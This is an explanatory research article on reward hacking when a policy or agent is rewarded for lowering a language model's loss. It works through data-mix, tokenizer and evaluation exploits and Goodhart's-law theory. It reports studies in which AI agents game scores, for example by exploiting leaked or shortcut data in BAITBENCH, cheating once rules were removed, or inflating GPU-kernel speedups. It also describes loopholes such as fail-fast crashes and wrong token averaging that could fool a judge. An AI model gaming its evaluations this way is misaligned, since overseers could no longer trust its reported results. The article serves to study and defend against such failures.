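A policy that chooses the training data can lower the reported loss by choosing easier text. Suppose the student's loss is 0.5 on easy text and 4.0 on hard text. Its average loss is then 2.25 on an even mix and 0.85 on a mix with 90% easy text. If the policy's reward is the drop in training loss, it earns 1.40 for switching from the first mix to the second, although the student has learned nothing. Cutting the loss on hard text from 4.0 to 3.6 would be real progress, but it lowers the even-mix average by only 0.20. The policy is rewarded for the switch even if the student gets worse. If the losses rise to 0.6 on easy text and 5.0 on hard text, the reported average after the switch is 1.04, still less than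 half of the original 2.25.

Measuring the loss on a fixed held-out set removes this incentive, because the policy no longer controls p. The designer still has to choose the mix of text in that set well. If 90% of it is easy text, an improvement on easy text counts nine times as much as an equal improvement on hard text, and the policy will neglect the hard text.

### When an outer training loop exposes the incentive

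Gradient descent doesn't train the student to seek easier data, because each step only lowers the loss on the current batch. But the policy is trained over a longer horizon, where changing the data can increase its reward.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round and becomes trivial to predict.

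If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero gives an average loss of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the loss but lowers the next round's loss by 1, so the average falls to 1.25.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test by making honest predictions. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the loss function hadn't changed, large populations often learned to give the bad prediction that made the next round easier.

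Their second test used reinforcement learning. Cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should defect, because it counts only the current reward. Adding population-based training made many such agents cooperate. With a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over a set number of steps, agents cooperated only when that number was greater than one.

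A discount factor of zero did not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, an agent using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly received 0 for cooperating after cooperating and −0.5 for defecting after defecting. It therefore overestimated the immediate value of cooperating.

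Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions change what users like and which users stay. Its accuracy improved faster with population-based training, but users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so tests of weaker recommenders would have missed it.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each manipulation. It brought behaviour close to normal in both simple tests, though up to 20% cooperation remained when populations were small and replacement was very frequent, and it did not work well in the recommender simulation. All three environments were designed to contain the incentive, so the experiments show that an outer loop can expose it, but not how often this happens in real training.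 A policy that learns to choose a student's data is an outer loop of the same general kind.

### Smaller units

A policy that can change the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can lower the loss per token by making the tokens shorter, since a short token usually contains less to predict. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 per token at 2 bytes per token, and another has a loss of 3.2 per token at 4 bytes per token. The first has the lower loss per token, but its loss per byte is 1.0 and the second's is 0.8, so the second predicts the text better.

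Researchers usually express this as bits per byte:

bits per byte = (loss per token) / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A policy can lower its loss per token by choosing a smaller vocabulary, because each token then covers less text. OpenAI instead scored entries in bits per byte in Parameter Golf, a 2026 contest to train the best small language model in ten minutes on eight GPUs, with code and weights limited to 16 MB. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report in *Parameter Golf* that a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens covers about 2.4 bytes per token on the contest's text, and one of 8,192 covers about 3.7. The baseline used the smaller vocabulary and scored 1.2244 bits per byte, which is a loss of 2.04 nats per token. The best verified score was 1.058 bits per byte, which would be a loss of 2.71 nats per token with the larger vocabulary. A reward based on loss per token would therefore prefer the much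 weaker baseline.

Loss per byte is still misleading if the tokenizer drops part of the text. *TokEval* (2026) describes tokenizers that cover only 224 of the 256 possible bytes and have no entry containing an opening curly bracket, because some bytes never occurred in the sample used to build them. When a tokenizer deletes a character, its model skips a prediction that a model with a complete tokenizer has to make. Dividing by the bytes of the original text makes the problem worse, since deleted characters then count as text predicted with zero loss. The designer also has to check that the tokens reproduce the original text exactly.

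### A different evaluation of the same model

The measured loss also depends on how much earlier text the model can see. The baseline evaluation in Parameter Golf split the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the tokens at the start of each block had almost no context. Participants switched to overlapping windows that gave each scored token 960 earlier ones. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that this lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the verified improvement over the whole contest. It didn't change the model, and it required 16 times as much computation during evaluation. The lower score is a real gain for someone who will use the model with that much context, but a policy rewarded for it has learned nothing about training.

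Other entries kept training the model on the evaluation text. The rules allowed this only if the program scored each piece of text before learning from it. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes reaching 0.9642 with a cache of short token sequences before the organisers retroactively banned such caches. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 of 1,478 scored submissions from their analysis because they scored below 0.9, which suggested that validation data had leaked into the model.

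Most participants used coding agents, and OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that these agents sometimes copied and built on ideas from submissions that broke the rules but scored unusually well. Some days brought hundreds of submissions, so the organisers used an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human review. They also reproduced every record on the main leaderboard themselves.

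### Test data and reused validation sets

A policy can lower the reported loss most directly by training on the test data, and an agent may find answers that nobody meant to provide. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered the solution to a cybersecurity task in a configuration file.

A policy can also overfit a validation set that it never reads. Each reward carries a little information about that set, and over many attempts the policy can find choices that suit those particular examples. Suppose the correct labels are fair coin flips, so no method can beat 50% on new data. An agent submits 100 random sets of guesses and sees the score of each. It can keep the best set, or reverse every set that scored below 50% and take a majority vote over all 100. The table shows the expected scores, calculated from the binomial distribution.

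| Validation examples | Best of 100 guesses | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 53% | 57% |
| 20,000 | 51% | 52% |

Large validation sets make it much harder to overfit through repeated scoring. The NanoGPT contest uses 10,485,760 validation tokens. If the losses on individual tokens were independent with a standard deviation of 3, the average would have a standard error of only about 0.0009. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the true error is somewhat larger. Overfitting is therefore a small risk in that contest compared with changes to the evaluation code.

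### Charging the policy for time

Running time gives an agent that writes training code another way to gain reward without a better model. A script may run for seconds or for half an hour, but ordinary reinforcement learning treats both as one action. Reward-rate Policy Gradient, the method that Tian and Yang introduced in September 2026, aims for the highest reward per second over the long run:

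ρ = E[r] / E[δ]

Here r is a script's reward and δ is its running time. The program does not divide each reward by its time. It estimates a price of time, ρ̂, and charges each script for the seconds it used:

relative reward = r − ρ̂·δ

Dinkelbach iteration finds the script with the highest reward per second by repeatedly updating a penalty on running time. Suppose script A earns a reward of 6.8 in 400 seconds and script B earns 6.5 in 250. With no time penalty, A is better. A earns 0.017 per second, so that becomes the new penalty per second. Subtracting the penalty leaves A with a relative reward of 0 and B with 2.25, so B is now better. B's rate of 0.026 becomes the next penalty, which leaves A with −3.6 and B with 0. B is still better, so the penalty stays at 0.026, the highest rate available.

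The program has to estimate the reward rate from past runs. After each batch, it fits a probability distribution to the rewards and the logarithms of the running times, giving older runs less weight. It then draws 1,000 possible reward rates from the fit and uses the 95th percentile as its estimate. Finally, it updates the policy with the relative rewards and starts the next batch from the scripts that scored highest on them.

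Tian and Yang prove bounds on how far approximate prices can be from the best possible rate, but the bounds can be loose. If each estimate is within 10% of the correct value and the slowest script takes ten times as long as the fastest, the price is only guaranteed to be between 9% and 110% of the best rate.

**The fail-fast loophole** follows directly from the formula. In the NanoGPT version, where the basic reward is 10 − L, a 200-second run that reaches a loss of 3.3 at a price of 0.05 per second receives

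(10 − 3.3) − 0.05 × 200 = −3.3

The policy would learn to write broken code, because a script that crashes at once receives a relative reward of about 0 and working scripts would often receive less. The penalty per second is meant to equal the reward a second yields when the policy uses it well, so a run that gains reward at an average rate or worse tends to have a negative relative reward.

The fix described earlier deducts 75 points for the full 1,500-second time limit and another 10 as a penalty, so the crash receives −85 instead. The problem doesn't arise if the reward has no time penalty. Under the 1/L reward, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also describes, any run that finishes earns more than a crash.

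**Threshold bonuses** give a script 5 points for getting below a loss of 3.28, plus 100 times its margin below 3.28, up to a margin of 0.03. Tian and Yang leave these bonuses out when they estimate the price, so that a bonus "cannot inflate the price of a second". Suppose past scripts typically reached 3.27 in 200 seconds. They earned 6.73 points without the bonuses, which gives a price of 0.034, and 12.73 points with them, which gives 0.064. The table compares two made-up scripts at both prices.

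| Script | Reward | At 0.034 per second | At 0.064 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 3.27 in 250 seconds | 12.73 | 4.3 | −3.2 |
| Stops at 4.5 after 100 seconds | 5.50 | 2.1 | −0.9 |

At the higher price, the policy would do better by stopping early, even though the bonus is meant to make it reach the target. Leaving out the bonuses avoids this, but then the price no longer equals the rate of reward the policy receives, so the convergence proof doesn't strictly apply to the NanoGPT version.

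Tian and Yang also tested the method on 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark based on machine-learning competitions. They compared it with ordinary training of the same model on scores alone, using the same total time for both. The average improvement was 19.2%, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On one task, identifying who wrote horror stories, the example script from the ordinary agent took 13 seconds and had a loss of 0.727, while the one from the new method took 5 seconds and had a loss of 0.469.

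On NanoGPT, the new method's margin below the 3.28 target was 85.7% larger than the ordinary agent's at the same time budget. The absolute difference is probably small, since both rewards cap their bonus at a margin of 0.03. Beyond that, the new method's reward gains only 0.001 for every further 0.001 reduction in loss, and the ordinary agent's gains nothing. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how the new reward weighs time, because the ordinary agent's reward used a different formula, based on the time needed to reach the target, with 0.001 of loss equivalent to 20 seconds.

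The NanoGPT setup has several protections against a false loss. The program measures the running time from outside the script. Each script must use exactly the required validation tokens and report its loss every 125 steps and at the end. A second language model checks for violations, such as summing the loss over fewer tokens but dividing by the full number. A script that did this with half the tokens would report a loss of 1.65 instead of 3.3.

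But the script still computes and prints its own validation loss, and the validation files are in the same folder as the training files. The protection therefore depends on the judge detecting every trick. Having the judge vote three times on each script adds little, because its randomness is turned off and the votes will usually be the same.

### What machine-learning agents do when a shortcut exists

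Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often agents take a shortcut that inflates a score. They gave seven models artificial prediction tasks with 100, 10,000 or 100,000 examples and told them to get the best possible score on a public test set. A second test set, which the agents never saw, did not contain the shortcut. The three tasks had different shortcuts:

- In the first, many examples came from the same source, such as one user, and every source had its own random offset. An agent could look up the offset from the training data, but the hidden test used new sources.
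- In the second, the training data contained near-copies of the public test examples with the same answers.
- In the third, the labels were coin flips, as in the calculation above, so any lasting score above 50% had to come from fitting the public labels.

Half the runs included a validity rule against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Two language models classified each submitted solution as reward hacking or not.

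| Model | Score only | With validity rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% | 57.1% |

The rule lowered the overall rate by 6.2 percentage points, mostly because of GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded any, its rate was 46.8%. Asking agents to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it made almost no difference, with rates of 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it.

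The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with random labels. These figures include more than deliberate cheating, because the judges were told to also count ordinary optimisation that produced a solution dependent on the shortcut. In the score-only runs, using a source's past values could also look like normal modelling. The runs with the validity rule are harder to excuse. Six of the seven models also showed some awareness of the shortcut in most of their hacked runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned its validity in about a third of its hacked runs.

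Before building these tasks, Prasad and colleagues had agents try to lower the loss of real language models using autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent edits a small model's training code and keeps the changes that lower its validation loss. None of the five agents they tried clearly cheated, even when pressured to impress investors or given impossible targets. In a different setup, agents had to improve a small model's benchmark score. After the researchers removed the rules against specific kinds of cheating, such as training on test data, the agents cheated in four of five runs. Prasad and colleagues attribute the lack of clear cheating in autoresearch to its clear instructions and strict procedure, but they ran few trials, and the two setups differ in many other ways.

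Searching for a lower loss can also produce real improvements. After language models repeatedly leaked future tokens to the student, Si and colleagues fixed the evaluation settings and wrote their own final test, in which the student predicts one token at a time. With that test in place, an evolutionary search with Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time to reach a loss of 3.28 from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

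*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) trains its agent by reinforcement learning, with validation bits per byte as the reward and code edits as the actions. It stops unpromising runs early, which makes the search up to 2.4 times as efficient, and it beat human experts on a single-GPU task. The paper proves that the search converges to the lowest bits per byte the agent can reach. However, if an edit could change how bits per byte is measured, the lowest value might come from a false measurement rather than the best model.

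### Separating the agent's score from the grade

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two scores. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code using a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code and keeps a rewrite only if the rewritten agent's solutions score better on private data. The research agent never sees that data, so it can't directly optimise the score that decides whether a rewrite is kept.

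Over eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The outer agent sees this grade after every attempt, so the private data gradually become a reused validation set. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks, where it matched or beat an agent that human engineers had developed over two years.

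They also measured reward hacking on a new kind of task, writing faster GPU code. The agents optimised each piece of code for its speed in isolation, and the researchers then inserted it into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The original agent hacked the score in 21 of 38 cases (55%), an intermediate version in 15 (39%) and the final one in 12 (32%). The human-built agent did so in 15 cases, and the difference of three cases between it and the final agent could easily be chance.

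Separate scores may have discouraged hacking, but we can't be sure they were the cause because no comparison run selected agents by their public scores. One of the rewrites added a reminder to every coding prompt that a private test would decide the score, which may have helped. Another made a scoring program keep running when a single test case failed. That repair was useful, but it also means the agent's code could affect how its own evaluation ran.

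### Which defences apply

Each defence stops or reveals only some of these manipulations. The table assumes that the designer's final test uses separate code but the same units as the reward.

| Manipulation | Fixed held-out data | Loss per byte | Evaluator the policy can't edit | Fresh final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training text | Stops it | – | – | Reveals it |
| Shorter tokens | – | Stops it | – | – |
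| False averaging | – | – | Stops it | Reveals it |
| Training on validation data | – | – | – | Reveals it |
| Overfitting a reused validation set | – | – | – | Reveals it |

An evaluator that the policy can't edit should also run on a separate machine, load the finished student, and keep the validation text where the policy can't access it. The student then can't train on that text unless the training data contains copies of it. The evaluator must also give the student only the tokens before the one it has to predict. Otherwise, a change to the attention mechanism could let the student see the answer.

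A final test on fresh data reveals a problem only after training, and the data stays fresh only if the result is never used as a reward. For language models, the designer can instead draw new validation text for each round of policy training and score every student in that round on the same sample. At 10.5 million tokens per round, the 68 rounds in the experiment by Si and colleagues would have needed about 713 million tokens, which is feasible for web text. Losses from different rounds would no longer be directly comparable, so computing a loss-difference reward would require testing both the earlier and the later student on the new sample.

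## How do these failures relate to reward misspecification in general?

A reward is misspecified when maximising it differs from achieving what its designer wants. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Loss rewards depend on the regularity that runs with a lower measured or predicted loss usually produce better students, and training a policy on the loss can make that regularity less reliable.

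### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The table matches each to a failure from the earlier sections or the calculation below.

| Kind | Why the proxy and the goal separate | Example with a loss reward |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also selects for errors in the score | The best of 100 noisy forecasts looks better than it is |
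| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship fails | An exponential fitted to steps 100 to 300 is wrong at step 10,000 |
| Causal | The designer's own intervention changes the relationship | A tuning program cuts the learning rate early, which lowers the loss but slows later progress |
| Adversarial | Another agent acts on the proxy for its own ends | A policy rewarded for low training loss switches the student to easier text |

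The extremal kind includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. A simple formula fits well over a limited range of data because the terms it leaves out are small there, but optimisation then moves to where those terms matter. A loss curve with the wrong assumed shape matches this description quite closely. In other cases, the relationship itself changes outside the observed range. For example, Tissue and colleagues fitted a formula to runs with positive learning rates, and it predicts further progress at a learning rate of zero, where the student can't change.

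Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on who acts. If a designer's search program finds the misleading schedule, the failure is causal. If a policy finds it because the designer rewards low loss, the failure is adversarial, and Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a cobra effect. The name comes from a story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. In their description, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the designer had treated as constant. The difficulty of the training text and the length of a token are both such causes. The policy can change them without understanding the designer's goal or intending to deceive anyone.

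*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the data that supported the proxy contain little evidence of them.

### Choosing the best of many forecasts

Suppose a designer stops 100 runs early and forecasts their final losses. All the runs would have ended at the same loss, and the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The run with the best forecast will appear, on average, about 0.075 better than it is, because the largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. With 10 runs the figure is 0.046, and with 10,000 it is 0.116.

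Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, analysed this effect for people choosing between investments or other options. Even when each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to disappoint. In their simplest example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

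They recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the designer expected beforehand. If the true final losses vary with standard deviation τ and the forecast errors with standard deviation σ, both normally distributed, then

expected advantage = forecast advantage × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where both advantages are measured from the average run. With τ = σ = 0.03, the best of 100 runs appears 0.106 better than average, and half of that is real. With τ = 0.01, it appears 0.079 better, but only 0.008 is real.

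If every forecast has the same σ, the adjustment corrects the designer's expectations without changing which run looks best. If some forecasts are noisier than others, it can change which run looks best. Suppose τ is 0.03, run A appears 0.06 better than average with σ = 0.03, and run B appears 0.09 better with σ = 0.09. After the adjustment, A's expected advantage is 0.03 and B's is 0.009.

Chance errors in the forecasts differ from run to run, so they average out over the thousands of runs a policy trains on. If a schedule won only by chance, a second forecast would on average show no advantage for it. But a wrong curve shape gives the same schedule the same undeserved credit every time, so the policy learns to repeat that schedule. The Bayesian adjustment does not correct this error unless the designer already knows which schedules it favors.

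The size of the rare, extreme errors also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimising the proxy further does not help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They prove that the tails of the error distribution determine which form applies, and that long tails favour the strong form.

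The three-point formula's estimates of the floor have very long tails, because the formula divides by a difference that noise can bring close to zero. In the example run, whose true loss is 2 + 2/√t, the difference is 0.033. If each measured loss has an error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.024. With that much noise, about 0.6% of honest runs would get a predicted floor below zero, which is impossible. Among 100 such runs, the chance of at least one negative floor is about 44%, and a program that picks the lowest floor would then choose a run with a negative one.

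### When a proxy can reverse a ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of a proxy that is open to hacking. Let J(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward and Ĵ(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)

A proxy is hackable if even one change of policy, from π′ to π, raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Discounted loss differences are hackable because, with γ = 0.9, the made-up run that ended at a loss of 2.8 got a higher return than the one that ended at 2.7.

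Their introductory example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but never reverses a ranking. If only the attic is rewarded, a ranking does reverse, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

Randomness makes such reversals much harder to avoid. Take a reward of 1 for a final loss below 3.28 and 0 otherwise. If each policy always ends at the same loss, this reward never ranks a higher loss above a lower one. It can when outcomes vary. A policy that always ends at 3.29 scores 0, while one that ends at 3.27 half the time and at 4.0 the other half scores 0.5 on average. The second policy's average loss is 3.635, so a designer who cares about average loss would prefer the first.

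Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem also allows identical rankings.) The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because it applies to any set that includes all small variations of some policy.

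For a finite list of policies, they found that a useful proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, if the proxy and the true reward each prefer one policy to the other, their rankings must be either the same or reversed. The result gives some hope for a controller that picks from a short list of schedules without randomising, but it doesn't show that any particular loss forecast is safe.

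The definition is deliberately strict. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never find the policies that the proxy misranks. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers the definition too restrictive to separate reasonable proxies from bad ones. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should require the proxy to have been reasonable to begin with and specify how low the true reward must fall. A loss formula that predicts ordinary runs well would probably meet the first requirement, so its failure under optimisation would count as hacking rather than the result of an obviously bad reward.

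### Why shaping keeps the ranking and a fitted curve usually does not

Potential-based shaping lowers every policy's return from a given state by the same amount, even when the potential is inaccurate, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is one of the two cases the theorem allows.

The error in a fitted-curve reward doesn't cancel. If the forecast is the true final loss plus an error e, the policy's average reward is

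Ĵ(π) = −E[L_T] − E[e]

The error doesn't change the ranking if its average, E[e], is the same for every policy. But a policy that controls the learning rate changes the shape of the loss curve, and the error depends on that shape. In the earlier example, the exponential forecast was 0.075 too high for the run that followed a power law and exact for the run that followed an exponential, and this difference reversed their order.

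A limit on the error would limit how badly the forecast can misrank policies. If the average error always lies between −0.005 and 0.005, the forecast can only misrank policies whose true average losses differ by less than 0.01. The formula by Luo and colleagues had typical errors of about this size, but only on average across the schedules they tested. A designer could rely on such a limit only if they knew it also held for schedules the policy has yet to find.

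*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from rewards to predictions. It covers agents that train inside a learned model of their environment and calls the model exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of some pair of policies. If the set of policies includes all small variations of some policy, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same return. Unlike with rewards, restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists.

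The paper also shows how far ahead an agent can safely plan if the designer tolerates small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, and let ε be the largest tolerable reversal in return. The longest safe horizon, measured as 1/(1−γ), is

H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1, an error of 0.01 gives a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.001 gives about 33. Making the model ten times more accurate therefore extends the horizon only about threefold. These figures don't apply directly to fitted curves, which predict a loss rather than the student's full next state. But the formula still points to a trade-off, since a short horizon gives the policy less room to exploit a forecast but brings back short-horizon bias.

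### What happens as optimisation grows

The main experiments on this question date from 2022 and 2023 and used agents far weaker than current ones. They are now mainly of historical interest, although later work still builds on them.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in the video game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned lower true reward, and for four of those the drop was sudden.

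In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute, but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car smoothly onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised average speed because the many cars on the highway never had to slow down, but the stopped car never completed its commute. Average speed was negatively correlated with the true reward. Most of the other proxies tested were positively correlated with it, and hacking still occurred with some of them. A designer therefore can't rule out hacking by showing that predicted loss correlates well with final loss over ordinary runs.

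Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

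The gold score first rose and then fell. When the program generated n answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

R = d · (α − β·d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The distance d measures how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell more slowly with distance.

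They explain the two terms with the classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Selecting for independent, normally distributed noise makes the gold score rise less than the proxy score but never makes it fall, as in the Bayesian calculation above, so the decline needs another cause. They attribute most of it to extremal failures, where answers move outside the range on which the proxy was trained. Unlike in Pan's experiments, a larger policy did not over-optimise more, although they compared only two sizes. They also considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger models. Agents inflated their test scores in the experiments by Prasad and colleagues, which suggests that this warning now applies.

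In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often the true reward rises and then falls. They created small artificial environments, drew random true rewards and mixed each with another random reward to get proxies of varying quality. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and these points fill a region with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space. Optimising the proxy reward moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face, which can take it away from the true goal.

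In a made-up training problem with the same geometry, a policy can improve the student by x on easy text and y on hard text. Each unit of x takes two units of computation, each unit of y takes one, and the policy has seven units of computation in total. The designer values x + y, but the reward is 3x + y, so the policy first moves in the direction (3, 1).

| Stage | x | y | Reward, 3x + y | True value, x + y |
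|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computation runs out | 3 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Reward reaches its maximum | 3.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Best for the designer | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Once the computation runs out, the policy can gain only by replacing hard text with easy text. Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below the length of the reward vector times sin θ, where θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true goal. Here the angle is 26.6° and the threshold is 1.41. The gain per unit of distance is 3.16 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops the policy at the best point on its path, which is still far from the best point available. In their experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

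They also found the problem was less severe for short-sighted agents. This agrees with the safe-horizon result and makes the conflict with short-horizon bias worse.

#### What work from 2026 adds

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects a proxy, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports one. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that selection could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With noise-free labels, this relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation. With noisy labels, the fit was slightly worse, and for the smallest proxy, log M fitted just as well as √(log M).

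This growth is very slow, since five hundred times as much data raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the amount of optimisation should increase with the logarithm of the data, because stopping sooner forgoes gains and going further risks over-optimising. They compare this to picking the best of many normally distributed values using noisy information, as in the example of the 100 runs. In their tests, they selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and they did not use loss forecasts. If forecasts behave similarly, a designer who has checked a formula against only a few finished runs should not use it to search through thousands of schedules.

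Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) studies when a policy starts to exploit a flaw. The company trained a one-billion-parameter language model to write short texts following a list of formal rules, and secretly added a reward for using an unrelated word, such as "silver". When a text earned the task reward only if it passed every rule, which the model almost never managed, half the texts contained the word after 38 training steps. When the task reward was the average over seven rules, so the model could improve gradually, it took 77 steps for half the texts to contain the word.

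A rewarded behavior could become common even if it was rare at first. In a separate story-writing test, the model used the word "Tuesday" in 0.16% of its texts initially and in 47.7% after 100 steps of training with a reward for that word.

Prime Intellect concludes that hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on the reward's specification. The flaw was present in every rewarded run, so the model could always exploit it, and the dynamics only affected how fast it did. For agents that write training code, this suggests that the risk of hacking grows over time. Real improvements become harder to find as the code gets better, while a trick such as averaging the loss over the wrong number of tokens still raises the reward by just as much.

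### Even the true loss is a proxy

Even if the designer finished every run and measured held-out loss perfectly, the reward would still be an average over tokens, while people care about what a model can do. Two students with the same average can differ a lot in what they do well. Suppose the held-out text is half prose and half code. One student has a loss of 3.4 on prose and 1.0 on code, and another has 3.6 and 0.8. Both average 2.2, but the second gives a typical ten-token piece of code e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability that the first does.

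Rare behaviour hardly affects the average loss. If a change to the training data raises the loss by 5 on one token in 100,000, the average rises by 0.00005. The standard error on the NanoGPT validation set is about 0.0009, as estimated earlier, so the change would be too small to detect even if those tokens were safety warnings or drug doses.

In Jiang and colleagues' data-mixing experiment on real models, their method slightly raised both validation loss on the training dataset and accuracy on language tests. The differences were small and the losses were not exactly equal, so this is only weak evidence that students with equal loss differ in ability. It does show that ranking students by that loss can order them differently from ranking them by test accuracy, although the choice of validation text may explain part of the disagreement.

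A policy that chooses data or objectives can make such differences larger, because reinforcement learning selects only for low loss. If the validation text contains no legal documents, dropping them from the training data doesn't reduce the policy's reward, and it frees computation for text that helps lower the validation loss. Skalse and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that optimising a reward that omits some relevant features can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad. The result assumes that each further improvement is worth less than the last, and that improving one feature requires giving up more and more of the others.

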